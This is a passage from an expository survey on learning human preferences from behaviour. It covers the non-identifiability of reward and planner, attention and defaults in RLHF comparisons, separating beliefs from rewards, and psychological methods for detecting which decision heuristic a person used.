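Armstrong and Mindermann use a similar argument to show that simplicity cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If we negate the reward and change the planner so that it reverses the sign of any reward it receives, the two changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The same choices therefore fit a woman who wants to avoid losses and misjudges floods, and a woman who wants to lose money and nearly always acts against her own wishes. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program.

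The explanation that most people would accept is probably longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. Their main argument is that a full account of a person would have to give the size of every bias in every situation. For example, an experiment by Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete planner would need to include the strength of this anchoring effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

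If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity makes the problem worse. A common way to formalise that preference is to halve the prior probability of an explanation for every extra bit. An account of the householder that is 100 bits longer than a degenerate one then starts out $2^{100}$ times less likely. No observation of her behaviour can change that ratio, because both accounts predict the same behaviour.

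### What the proofs depend on

The length of a program depends on the programming language. As Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, someone could invent a language in which the true planner and reward have the code "00" and every other pair, including the degenerate ones, takes an enormous program to describe. The complexities of the same object in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. The results therefore hold only for languages in which the steps from one pair to another are short. It is an open question which languages count as reasonable.

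This is a real gap in the proof, but it does little to help a modeller, who would already need to know a good deal about the true explanation to invent a language that favours it. A modeller might reasonably choose a language in which common human errors have short descriptions and a desire for ruin has a long one. But the modeller would then be relying on a view about people that came from neither simplicity nor the householder's insurance.

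The proofs also count every function from rewards to policies as a possible planner, including one that ignores the reward. A modeller can exclude that planner by assuming that people respond to what they want. This does not exclude the greedy pair, because its planner does respond to reward. The modeller can exclude that pair too by restricting the reward. A reward that depends only on money and damage cannot give 0 for turning down insurance at 590 and 1 for turning it down at 610, since both leave the householder in the same position. Enough restrictions of this kind can leave only one answer. The Boltzmann-rational model with a fixed β is an extreme case, in which the share of people who choose each option completely determines the differences in reward.

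The theorem is therefore compatible with successful inference under a restricted model. It shows that such inference depends on the restrictions, and that no amount of behaviour can test all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these restrictions normative assumptions, which include beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

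A modeller who asks the householder what she believes still needs such an assumption, because her answer is also behaviour, and for any reward, some planner would give the same answer. To learn from it, the modeller has to assume that she tries to tell the truth and has some access to the belief she acts on. Most people would readily accept that assumption, which is a good reason to use it. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few minimal assumptions will let modellers infer the rest from data, perhaps in models that fit particular biases.

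### Attention and defaults in pairwise comparisons

The same problem arises in the comparisons that developers collect for RLHF. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a person who compares answers A and B without noticing everything that matters:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \eta + \beta\,(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards the person would assign after taking in all the relevant information. The default η is a pull towards one answer that is unrelated to the difference in reward, perhaps because that answer comes first or has a familiar format. The multiplier β acts as the rationality parameter but can now vary from one comparison to the next. It is high when the difference is easy to see and close to zero when the difference takes a lot of effort to find.

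Xing borrows the form of the equation from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of information against the cost of obtaining it. In that theory, β is the inverse of this cost. Xing proposes the equation as a simplified model of how comparisons measure reward in RLHF, and does not derive it for RLHF from the theory.

Suppose that people choose A 62% of the time, so that the log odds are 0.5. All of the following explanations fit.

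| Default η | Attention β | Reward difference $r_A - r_B$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | A is slightly better |
| 0 | 0.1 | 5 | A is much better, but few people notice |
| 1.5 | 1 | −1 | B is better, but people favour A's presentation |
| 0.5 | 0 | Any value | The choices contain no information about reward |

The usual Boltzmann-rational model with β fixed at 1 allows only the explanation in the top row. If B is fluent but contains a serious factual error that takes ten minutes to check, the second row may be closer to the truth, and a reward model trained on these choices would treat the error as a minor flaw. The most useful part of Xing's analysis is the distinction between answers that are close in value, which need no further work, and answers whose difference is hard to see, which need more careful evaluation.

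Xing proves that the ambiguity extends to any set of comparisons. Choose whatever rewards and attention multipliers you like, and then set the default for each pair to

$$\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(r_i - r_j)$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the observed log odds for items $i$ and $j$. The model now fits every comparison exactly. The construction resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's, with the default taking up whatever the chosen reward fails to explain. If β is zero everywhere, the default even behaves like the planner that ignores reward.

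If every default is zero and one item in each pair wins a majority, the rewards must rank each pair as the majority does, but this does not determine their sizes. Suppose the log odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit with β = 1 throughout. Rewards of 100, 1 and 0 fit equally well if β is 1/99 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and 1/50 for A and C. A system choosing between B for certain and an even chance of A or C would be indifferent under the first set of rewards. Under the second, it would value the gamble at 50 and B at 1.

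The default $\eta$, the attention $\beta$ and the reward difference $r_A - r_B$ affect the choice only through the sum $\eta + \beta(r_A - r_B)$, so more labels cannot separate them. Even when the default is zero and attention is known, low attention makes labels much less informative. Suppose one of two answers is better by 1 and a learner must identify it with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, the learner needs at least 4 labels if β = 1, about 325 if β = 0.1 and about 32,400 if β = 0.01. A practical method may need more.

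Attention and ability differ a great deal between people in at least one task where they have been measured. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgements in which 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Because the experimenters had set the angles, Xing knew the true differences and could estimate a separate multiplier for each person. The estimates ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. With no default, the person with the lowest value would be right 61% of the time on a difference of 1, and the person with the highest 94%. The multiplier covers eyesight and effort as well as attention, and judging angles is not the same as judging chatbot answers. In most preference data, nobody has set the true difference in advance.

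### Measuring beliefs separately

The most direct remedy is to ask the householder what she believes. If she says that the chance of a flood is 3%, a modeller who accepts her answer can divide 600 by $0.03 \times 20{,}000$ and obtain a weight of 1. But if she says 2% and acts on a stronger feeling of risk, equivalent to a 3% chance, the modeller will infer a weight of 1.5. The jelly bean experiments suggest that this can happen.

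Another approach is to offer her a choice that states the probability. Suppose a random draw will cost her 20,000 with a stated probability of 1%, and she would pay up to 200 to avoid it. Her weight is then 1, so her flood insurance implies that she judges the probability of a flood to be 3%. This assumes that she takes stated probabilities at face value and minds losing 20,000 to a draw as much as losing it to a flood.

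In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) works out the general conditions for this approach. In the model, people value each option by multiplying the reward of every outcome by its judged probability and adding the results, then choose between options according to the Boltzmann formula. Beliefs and rewards affect choices only through these totals, so a change in one can largely make up for a change in the other. Lotteries with known probabilities avoid this problem because their value does not depend on what the person believes about the world. Helzner proves that choices between lotteries identify both the rewards and the rationality parameter if the lotteries differ enough from one another. With $K$ possible outcomes, this requires at least $K$ lotteries.

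A quantity can be identifiable and still be hard to estimate. Helzner simulated 100 sets of choices with three possible outcomes and compared two ways of using 50 choices. In one, all 50 were between options with unknown probabilities, and in the other, 25 were between lotteries. The lotteries made the rewards identifiable, but they narrowed the 90% intervals for the rewards by only about 0.8% and did not detectably reduce the error of the estimates. Helzner had not chosen the lotteries to be as informative as possible about rewards, and better ones might help more. Even so, the proof that rewards are identifiable does not justify trusting an estimate from 50 choices.

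In other cases, by contrast, more data of the same kind can never help. Helzner applied the model to language models' choices among 30 insurance claims, each described by 32 numerical features. The beliefs had 64 free parameters, but choices among 30 claims can reveal at most 29 independent differences in value. In the smaller simulated design, with 10 free parameters and up to 14 differences, the beliefs were identifiable in principle and the estimates were merely imprecise. Comparing the number of parameters with the number of differences takes very little effort, and it can save a modeller from collecting thousands of choices that cannot identify the beliefs.

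### Fixing beliefs in models of repeated choice

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice infer preferences from sequences of decisions, such as when to replace a car. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this field and inverse reinforcement learning have arrived at much the same mathematics, including the Boltzmann formula. In both fields, modellers assume that people maximise the reward they expect over time given their beliefs, and many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

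Time adds another unknown, the discount factor γ, which measures how much a person values next year's reward relative to this year's. Suppose that the householder would pay up to 570 today for a repair that prevents any flood damage next year. Then

$$\gamma \times p \times w \times 20{,}000 = 570$$

The same choices fit a discount factor of 0.95 with a probability of 1% and a weight of 3, or with a probability of 3% and a weight of 1. They also fit a discount factor of 0.475 with a probability of 3% and a weight of 2. Economists commonly choose a discount factor in advance and assume that people's beliefs match the frequencies in the data. They also assume a particular distribution for the random part of choice and set the reward of one option, such as doing nothing, to a fixed value. These assumptions can make the remaining rewards identifiable.

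A model that assumes the householder's beliefs match real flood frequencies will infer a weight of 3 whether or not she overrates floods. This assumption rules out the availability heuristic, and the model will fit her repairs equally well if the assumption is false. A longer record would help only if her beliefs changed while her preferences stayed the same, and if the modeller allowed for that possibility.

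Modellers accept this drawback because an estimated reward lets them predict behaviour in conditions nobody has observed yet. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. In it, Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences and calculated that a lower tax on new cars, together with a higher fuel tax, would benefit most citizens, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. If some of the apparent preferences were really mistaken beliefs about running costs, the prediction could fail once the new taxes drew people's attention to those costs.

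Accurate beliefs are a safer assumption for drivers, who often know their usual roads well. According to Rawat and Rust, Google researchers applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million trips to estimate drivers' preferences between routes, and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. But a system can recommend good routes without separating beliefs from preferences. If drivers avoid a road because they overestimate its delay, a model that treats them as well informed will attribute the choice to a dislike of the road and still correctly predict that they won't take it.

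### Decisions with known probabilities

It might seem that uncertainty can only make preferences harder to infer. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that the opposite can be true. Consider an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating someone who is not having one has a cost of $c$, and failing to treat someone who is has a cost of $1-c$. If the probability of a heart attack is $q$, the expected cost of treating is $c(1-q)$ and the expected cost of not treating is $(1-c)q$. Treatment is at least as good when

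$$c(1-q) \le (1-c)q, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad q \ge c$$

The doctor therefore treats every patient whose probability is at least $c$, and a learner can infer $c$ by finding the probability at which her decisions change. If she starts treating patients at 20%, then $c = 0.2$ and she regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every patient were either certainly having a heart attack or certainly not, doctors with very different values of $c$ would make the same decisions, so a learner could not infer $c$ from them.

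Estimating $c$ to within ε takes a number of decisions proportional to $1/(p_c\varepsilon)$, where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. Halving the error takes about twice as many decisions, whereas halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as many. This rate assumes that the doctor applies her threshold without random error. The estimate also depends on seeing borderline patients, so thousands of clear cases might reveal less about $c$ than a few hundred doubtful ones.

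Unlike the modeller in the flood insurance example, Laidlaw and Russell assume that both the doctor and the learner know the true probability for each patient. Suppose that the doctor recently missed a heart attack and now judges a true probability of 10% to be 20%. Her $c$ is still 0.2, so she now treats patients once the true probability reaches 10%. The learner then infers that $c = 0.1$ and that she regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the real figure is four. A learner can reliably infer someone's preferences from decisions under uncertainty only if it knows what the person thought the probabilities were.

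Laidlaw and Russell also allow for some kinds of imperfect decision. A doctor might ignore part of the patient's record but use the best possible rule based on the rest. They prove that a learner can still recover $c$ exactly if it knows the set of rules she considers. Under a further smoothness condition, it needs to know only a family of sets that includes hers. This is encouraging for modelling heuristics, which also leave information out. But the result requires the doctor to make the best possible use of the remaining information, and someone who estimates frequencies directly from vivid memories does not do this.

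### Choices from menus of two and three

Changing which options are available can also help to separate a heuristic from a preference. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, model a person who deliberates on a share α of occasions and then always picks the best option. The rest of the time, the person chooses intuitively, with probabilities proportional to how attractive each option seems. The probability of choosing $x$ from a menu $S$ is

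$$\rho(x,S) = (1-\alpha)\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y\in S} w(y)} + \alpha\,[x \text{ is the best option in } S]$$

where $w$ measures intuitive attraction and the bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If a person follows this model, choices from all menus of two and three options determine α, the attraction weights and the person's ranking uniquely.

Masatlioglu and Vu give an example in which people choose the best option least often. The table shows the choices among three of the example's four options.

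| Menu | Choose A | Choose B | Choose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40% | 60% | |
| A and C | 40% | | 60% |
| B and C | | 60% | 40% |
| A, B and C | 31.4% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

In the two-system model, A must be the best option even though it is the least popular. Adding C to the menu of A and B raises the odds of A against B from 0.67 to 0.92. In the Boltzmann-rational model, a third option never changes the odds between the other two. In the two-system model, the odds rise because C takes choices only from the intuitive part, while the deliberate choices stay with A, so A must be better than B. Adding A to the menu of B and C lowers the odds of B against C from 1.5 to 1 because B loses the deliberate choices it had when A was absent, so B must be better than C.

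The data fit a person who deliberates a fifth of the time, prefers A to B and B to C, and is intuitively three times as attracted to B or C as to A. The model makes the testable prediction that adding a fourth option with the same intuitive attraction as B and C will make A the most popular choice, with 28% against 24% for each of the others. Developers who collect only pairwise comparisons would not see the changes in odds that the ranking depends on.

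The method needs a fair amount of data even when the model is correct. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in the odds of A at the usual significance level, a modeller would need about 800 choices from the pair and 800 from the menu of three. If the person deliberated only 5% of the time, the modeller would need about 6,600 from each. Few people will make the same choice hundreds of times, so a modeller would probably combine the choices of many people. But if those people have different tastes, the group's odds between two options can also change when a third appears, even if each person is Boltzmann-rational.

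The uniqueness result also relies on the strong assumptions that the person deliberates equally often whatever the menu, never makes a mistake when deliberating, and keeps the same intuitive attractions throughout. Masatlioglu and Vu list five conditions on observed choices that hold exactly when the model is correct, so a modeller with enough data can check whether behaviour fits. Checking what the parts of the formula mean is harder. They point out that the same formula describes someone who follows a recommended ranking a fifth of the time and otherwise chooses at random in proportion to the weights. In that case A is the option somebody recommended, and the person may not prefer it at all.

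### What counts as an error

Every remedy so far includes a decision about which part of behaviour expresses a preference. Masatlioglu and Vu use the deliberate part, and Xing uses the judgement a person would reach after processing all the relevant information. These decisions are sensible, but nobody could discover them by watching people choose. Even the amount of error depends on the explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a person makes no mistakes under the greedy pair, while every action is a mistake under the anti-greedy pair, although both pairs predict the same behaviour.

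People's own views about rationality do not fully settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Slovic and Tversky's study of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people appear to violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Under this axiom, a component shared by two options should not affect which one a person prefers. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Specialists also disagree. Helzner describes an analysis by the philosopher Isaac Levi in which the same choices do not violate the axiom, because people who make them may have no definite preference between some of the gambles.

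The recent flood can also be interpreted in different ways. It may have distorted the householder's judgement, in which case an assistant should correct for it. But it may also have given her good evidence that her street floods more often than the official 1%, or taught her that the misery of a flood is worse than the financial loss. In either of those cases, the assistant should respect her choice. As with Ada and Cleo, telling her the true probability would help to distinguish a mistake from a preference. But if she continues to pay 600, she may not believe the figure.

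An assistant can make some decisions without knowing why she was willing to pay 600 for flood insurance. If the true probability of a flood is 1% and her weight is between 1 and 3, the insurance is worth between 200 and 600 to her. The assistant can therefore buy it at 150 and refuse it at 700. It needs to know more about her beliefs only when the price is between 200 and 600.

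## Finding out which heuristic a person used

Knowing how the householder arrived at her limit for flood insurance would help the assistant, because there is more reason to correct a judgement based on how easily floods come to mind than one based on official figures. Psychologists have tried for decades to infer from people's behaviour how they reach decisions. They call any procedure for reaching a decision a strategy, and heuristics are the strategies that ignore some information. In most of their experiments, people choose between two options after seeing a few pieces of information, called cues, such as a used car's mileage and age.

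### Why different strategies lead to the same choice

Suppose a rater compares two chatbot answers on whether each is accurate, complete, clear and short. These four yes/no cues have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A rater who uses take-the-best checks the cues in order of weight and, at the first cue where the answers differ, chooses the one that satisfies it. A rater who uses a weighted sum adds up the weights of the cues each answer satisfies and chooses the answer with the higher total. A rater who uses counting chooses the answer that satisfies more cues, whatever their weights. In the table, (1,1,0,0) means accurate and complete but neither clear nor short.

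| Pair | Answer A | Answer B | Take-the-best | Weighted sum | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1,0,0) | (0,0,0,1) | A | A (0.7 against 0.1) | A (2 against 1) |
| 2 | (1,0,0,0) | (0,1,1,0) | A | B (0.4 against 0.5) | B (1 against 2) |
| 3 | (1,0,0,0) | (0,0,1,1) | A | A (0.4 against 0.3) | B (1 against 2) |

Choosing A in Pair 1 doesn't show which strategy a person used. Choosing A in Pair 2 suggests take-the-best, and choosing B in Pair 3 suggests counting. Informative pairs are uncommon. Four yes/no cues allow 120 different pairs of answers, and all three strategies lead to the same choice in 84 of them. Take-the-best and the weighted sum lead to opposite choices in only 3, so a random sample of twenty pairs will probably include none of those 3.

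A learner that models take-the-best as a weighted sum will get the rater's reward wrong. A rater who uses take-the-best and checks accuracy first will always prefer an answer whose only merit is accuracy to an inaccurate one that is complete, clear and short. In a weighted sum, that choice requires accuracy to outweigh the other three merits combined. The learner would therefore estimate that accuracy has more than half of the total weight, when it really has 0.4.

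The list of candidate strategies may also be incomplete. A rater might check clarity first and turn to the other cues only if the answers are equally clear. This rater would choose A in Pair 1 and B in Pairs 2 and 3, just as someone who counts merits would. A researcher who tested only the three strategies in the table would find that counting merits fits these choices perfectly, and would wrongly conclude that the rater gives all four merits equal weight.

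Asking people how they decided only partly works, because they often don't know. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None mentioned the pair's position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

### Diagnostic pairs and maximum likelihood

The simplest method is to give people pairs on which the candidate strategies disagree, and see which strategy predicts their choices best. Bröder and Schiffer's version assumes that a person uses one strategy throughout and departs from it by mistake at a constant rate ε. If a strategy predicts $h$ of a person's $n$ choices, the probability of those choices is

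$$(1-\varepsilon)^{h}\,\varepsilon^{\,n-h}$$

The likelihood of a person's choices under a strategy is highest when the error rate ε equals the share of choices the strategy fails to predict. The method calculates this maximum likelihood for each strategy and assigns the person to the strategy with the largest one.

*Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) reviews experiments that classified people from their choices in this way. In a simulated stock market, participants bought information about pairs of companies and then chose which to invest in. When information was expensive, about 65% of them made choices compatible with take-the-best.

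The method fails when people switch between strategies. Suppose the rater sees Pair 2 and Pair 3 ten times each, and alternates between take-the-best and the weighted sum. In Pair 2, the rater chooses A five times and B five times. In Pair 3, both strategies lead to A, so the rater chooses it all ten times. Take-the-best and the weighted sum each predict 15 of the 20 choices, and counting predicts 5. The test cannot distinguish between the first two, and either answer would be wrong because it would describe someone who made no mistakes as using one strategy with an error rate of 25%.

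The pattern of supposed mistakes is a warning sign, because all five fall in Pair 2. If mistakes were equally likely in every trial, this would happen only 1.6% of the time. Hilbig and Moshagen's refinement allows a different error rate for each type of pair, so it could account for the pattern with error rates of 50% in Pair 2 and zero in Pair 3. But with those rates, take-the-best and the weighted sum fit the choices equally well, so they are still tied.

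### Several strategies or one flexible strategy

In a toolbox model, each person can have several strategies and switch between them. In the Bayesian model by Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, the modeller estimates which strategies a person has and how often the person uses each.

Two accounts could explain the alternating rater's choices. In one, the rater mixes take-the-best and the weighted sum in an unknown proportion and makes no mistakes. In the other, the rater uses only one of them, with an unknown error rate of up to 50%. If every proportion and every error rate is equally likely beforehand, the 20 choices are about 60 times as probable under the mixture. Each account has one unknown number, so the mixture's advantage does not come from having an extra one.

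But the rater might have used a single strategy that is not on the list. Suppose another rater always uses a weighted sum, with slightly different weights of 0.45, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10, and chooses according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 30. The answers in Pair 2 then both total 0.45, so this rater chooses each half the time. In Pair 3 the totals are 0.45 and 0.27, so the rater chooses A more than 99% of the time. These choices are almost exactly the same as those of the rater who alternates between strategies.

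Another pair would distinguish the two raters. If A is only accurate and B is complete, clear and short, the alternating rater still chooses A half the time, because that rater's two strategies disagree. The rater with the adjusted weights scores A at 0.45 and B at 0.55, and chooses A only about 5% of the time. A modeller has to know about both possibilities to think of including this pair.

Psychologists have the same disagreement about people in general. Some believe that people switch between distinct strategies, while others propose a single process in which people gather evidence until it passes a threshold. In this account, people with a low threshold stop after one good cue and seem to use take-the-best, while those with a high threshold go through all the cues and seem to use a weighted sum. Bröder and Newell (2008) concluded that the data could not settle the matter, because a switch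 of strategy can also be described as a change of threshold.

Later researchers tested a toolbox against a single adjustable strategy in two experiments. The toolbox predicted choices better, including choices not used to fit the models. People seemed to switch between using as little information as possible and using all of it. This supports toolbox models, although participants could see all the information, and people may behave differently when they have to search for it. Follow-up simulations showed that choices alone rarely distinguish the two accounts, because their predictions differ in only a small set of cases, like the extra pair in the rater example.

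Toolbox models also work less well when people are still learning. *Reconstructing the Bayesian Adaptive Toolbox* reports that existing models have difficulty when the environment changes and people look at only a small part of the available information. It proposes estimating the toolbox separately on each trial and adding a more detailed account of how people learn which strategy to use.

### Watching how people search

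Process data are records of how someone made a choice, such as response time, gaze and the information looked up. They can distinguish strategies that lead to the same choice. In a typical experiment, the computer hides each piece of information behind a box, and participants click to open it. In Pair 2, someone who uses take-the-best needs to open only two boxes, the ones showing the accuracy of A and of B. Someone who uses a weighted sum or counting needs to open all eight, and will probably go through all of one answer before starting the other. The alternating rater would open two boxes on half of the trials and eight on the rest, while the rater with the adjusted weights would open eight every time.

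People don't always search the way a heuristic predicts. Bröder and Newell describe an experiment in which 38% of participants kept buying a piece of information that was objectively useless. In other studies, participants bought more information than take-the-best required, even after the price went up. Someone may open all eight boxes and still decide on accuracy alone, so a full search is only weak evidence that they used a weighted sum. The expected search order can also be wrong. Take-the-best starts with the cue that is most often right when the options differ on it, but people with enough practice also considered how often the options differed on each cue. This makes sense because even a highly reliable cue is little use if it is nearly always the same for both options.

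### Classifying single decisions with machine learning

Most of these methods need many choices from each person. Machine-learning strategy identification instead tries to classify each decision separately. Its developers teach people known strategies, record their behaviour, and train a classifier to recognise each strategy from both the choice and the process data.

In their first experiment, 180 students at Syracuse University chose which of two used cars would last longer, using five cues. Each student learned take-the-best, counting or Δ-inference, which works like take-the-best but ignores a difference between the options unless it exceeds a set size Δ. The researchers excluded 14 students who departed from their learned strategy on more than a fifth of the trials. They extracted 26 features from each remaining student's 40 decisions, including the total time, the order in which the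 student opened the boxes, and whether the choice matched each strategy. They trained the classifiers on data from most of the students and tested them on data from 15 others.

The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It identified the strategy in 93.8% of the 600 test decisions, where guessing would have been right a third of the time. It recognised every use of counting, 91.5% of the uses of take-the-best and 89.5% of the uses of Δ-inference. All of its mistakes confused take-the-best with Δ-inference. The two strategies led to the same choice on 30 of the 40 trials and to similar searches. The most useful feature, which the researchers designed for this problem, recorded whether the cars differed on the cue before the one that decided the choice. If they did, a person using take-the-best would already have stopped.

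The second experiment replaced Δ-inference with the weighted sum and had 57 student participants. The best classifier was right on 91.8% of decisions. The random forest was almost as accurate, but it misclassified 26 of one student's 60 decisions. When the researchers assigned each of the 15 test students to the strategy that the random forest had detected most often, all 15 assignments were correct. An older method that applied maximum likelihood to choices and decision times got 13 right. With so few students, a difference of two is weak evidence that the new method is better. The older method also needs no training data.

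These figures come from people who were following instructions. In a third experiment, the students had learned no strategy, and the researchers rewarded choices that agreed with take-the-best. The share of available points that students earned rose from 69.7% in the first 20 trials to 90.1% in the last 20. The classifier detected a mixture of strategies at first and mainly take-the-best and Δ-inference later. This shift is plausible given the rewards, but the researchers couldn't check individual classifications because they didn't know which strategies the students had used. The classifier also had only three labels, so it had to give any other strategy one of those labels. The researchers suggest treating a decision as a guess if no strategy receives a probability above, say, 50%.

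Researchers can also use classifiers without a list of named strategies. In a task where people repeatedly choose which job to do next, they can train a classifier to predict each person's choices and then examine which features its predictions depend on. This produces a ranking of features, which might show that someone looks mainly for jobs worth many points and then for short deadlines. The ranking does not specify how the person combines the two. A learning system would still have to determine whether someone who pays little attention to deadlines considers them unimportant or overlooks them.

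### When people switch

Switching would be less of a problem if a modeller could predict it. One long-standing idea is that people weigh the benefit of a more accurate strategy against the effort it takes. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, express this as the value of computation, which is the reward a person can expect from using a strategy minus the cost of the time it takes:

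$$\text{value of computation} = E[\text{reward}] - k \times E[\text{time}]$$

Here $k$ is the value of a second spent on something else. Suppose take-the-best is right 75% of the time and takes 2 seconds, a weighted sum is right 85% of the time and takes 8 seconds, and $k$ is 0.3. If a correct choice is worth 10, take-the-best has a value of $7.5 - 0.6 = 6.9$ and the weighted sum has a value of $8.5 - 2.4 = 6.1$. If a correct choice is worth 100, the values are 74.4 and 82.6. The person should switch to the weighted sum when a correct choice is worth more than 18.

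Calculating these values before every decision would usually take longer than using the most accurate strategy. Lieder and Griffiths therefore propose that people learn to predict each strategy's speed and accuracy from visible features of a problem, such as the number of options or the range of payoffs. In earlier theories, such as SSL and RELACS, people learn only which strategy works best on average. If low and high stakes were equally common in the example, someone who learned this way would end up using the weighted sum for every decision. According to *When to use which heuristic*, SSL and RELACS can explain how people adapt when all the problems are of one type, but only the feature-based theory also explains how people switch strategies from one decision to the next when the types are mixed.

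The evidence reviewed by Bröder and Newell partly supports the idea that people choose a strategy by weighing costs and benefits. Across 11 experimental conditions with new tasks, the share of people who used take-the-best rose with its expected payoff relative to a weighted sum, with a correlation of 0.83. But when the payoffs changed after people had become used to a task, most kept their old strategy, and a hint about the change helped only slightly. Many people also began by looking at all the information and had to learn that they could safely ignore some of it. None of the 15 personality measures tested reliably predicted which strategy a person would use. A rater's history with a task may therefore predict their strategy better than current incentives or personality.

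### Personal toolboxes for risky choices

*What's in the Adaptive Toolbox and How Do People Choose From It?* (Mohnert, Pachur and Lieder, 2019) combined a toolbox model with a theory of switching. The researchers used data from 64 people who each made 276 choices between gambles, in two sessions a week apart. The candidate strategies were ten heuristics and the weighted sum, which for gambles means multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. One heuristic, minimax, chooses the gamble with the better worst outcome and ignores the probabilities. The researchers estimated which strategies each person had and then predicted choices they had held back.

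They also included prospect theory, the best-known descriptive theory of risky choice. In this theory, people do combine payoffs with probabilities, but they first distort both, for example by giving too much weight to rare outcomes.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum for everyone | 65.8% |
| One strategy for each person | 69.4% |
| Personal toolbox, strategies picked at random | 65.7% |
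| Personal toolbox, strategies picked by learned features | 68.6% |
| Personal toolbox, strategies picked by full costs and benefits | 73.3% |
| Prospect theory | 76.9% |

A model that assumed each person used several strategies did better than one that assumed a single strategy per person only when it also predicted which strategy the person would use for each problem. The best version assumes that people know the exact benefits and drawbacks of every strategy, but Lieder and Griffiths considered calculating these too slow to be realistic. The more plausible learning version did no better than the model with one strategy per person. The results support the view that people match strategies to problems, but they don't show how people do it.

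The estimated toolboxes contained 4.3 strategies on average. About 80% included the weighted sum and 71% included minimax. These contents are less certain than the predictions of people's choices, because an estimated toolbox can include a strategy the person never used if it matches choices they made with an unlisted one. The best toolbox model also overestimated people's average expected payoff, predicting 143 when they achieved 131, while prospect theory predicted 113.

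Estimating people's strategies can still correct a natural assumption about why they choose badly. Older adults often choose the gamble with the higher expected payoff less frequently than younger adults do. *Older adults select different but not simpler strategies than younger adults* (Bolenz and Pachur, 2024) reports that the two groups differ in which strategies they select, but not in how simple those strategies are. This is evidence against the assumption that older adults choose worse because they simplify more.

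### Heuristics that prospect theory can fit

Prospect theory best predicted people's choices between the gambles, but people may have chosen without distorting probabilities and combining them with payoffs. In *How the Twain Can Meet*, Pachur, Suter and Hertwig (2017) simulated choices made by heuristics and fitted prospect theory to them. The heuristics produced distinctive sets of parameters, which reflected, for instance, how much each heuristic relied on probabilities.

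Minimax shows how this can happen. If we take payoffs at face value, prospect theory values a gamble with two positive payoffs as

$$V = x_{\text{low}} + w(p)\,(x_{\text{high}} - x_{\text{low}}), \qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{g}}{\left(p^{g}+(1-p)^{g}\right)^{1/g}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the higher payoff and $g$ controls the distortion. When $g = 1$, there is none. When $g = 0.3$, probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% receive weights of 0.14, 0.16 and 0.27, so the probability hardly matters and the lower payoff dominates.

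Suppose gamble A pays 100 with 90% probability and otherwise nothing, and gamble B pays 50 or 30 with equal probability. Someone who uses minimax chooses B, because its worst payoff is 30. Under prospect theory with $g = 0.3$, A is worth 27 and B is worth 33, so the theory also predicts B, although A pays 90 on average and B only 40. A modeller who fitted prospect theory to many choices like this would conclude that the person distorts probabilities severely, even though the person never used them.

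Prospect theory and minimax do not always predict the same choice. If A's lower payoff rises from 0 to 25, minimax still leads to B, but prospect theory with the same $g$ now gives A a value of 45 and predicts A. A modeller can use pairs like this to test whether a fitted distortion is real. Pachur, Suter and Hertwig showed that modellers can also use the parameters themselves to detect heuristics. Whether someone misjudges probabilities or ignores them matters for a system meant to help people choose, because explaining the probabilities more clearly might help in the first case but would do nothing in the second.

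### Recalled cases, media reports or dread

People use the availability heuristic to judge how frequent something is, and here too several accounts can predict the same answer. In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) compared four accounts of how people decide which of two risks is more common.

| Account | What the person relies on | How the researchers measured it |
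|---|---|---|
| Recall | Cases among family, friends and acquaintances | The number of cases people said they could recall |
| Fluency | How easily the name of the risk comes to mind | Mentions in newspapers, or the time taken to recognise the name |
| Regressed frequency | A roughly accurate sense of the real frequency, pulled towards the average | Official statistics, moved 10% towards the average |
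| Risk category | The typical frequency of that kind of risk | The average for the category, such as diseases or accidents |

The category account predicts that people can only guess which of two cancers is more common, but in an early test German students were right 68% of the time. In a second study, 80 students judged all 276 pairs from a list of either 24 cancers or 24 infections.

| Account | Pairs with a prediction | Correct predictions, cancers | Correct predictions, infections |
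|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 24% | 78.0% | 62.7% |
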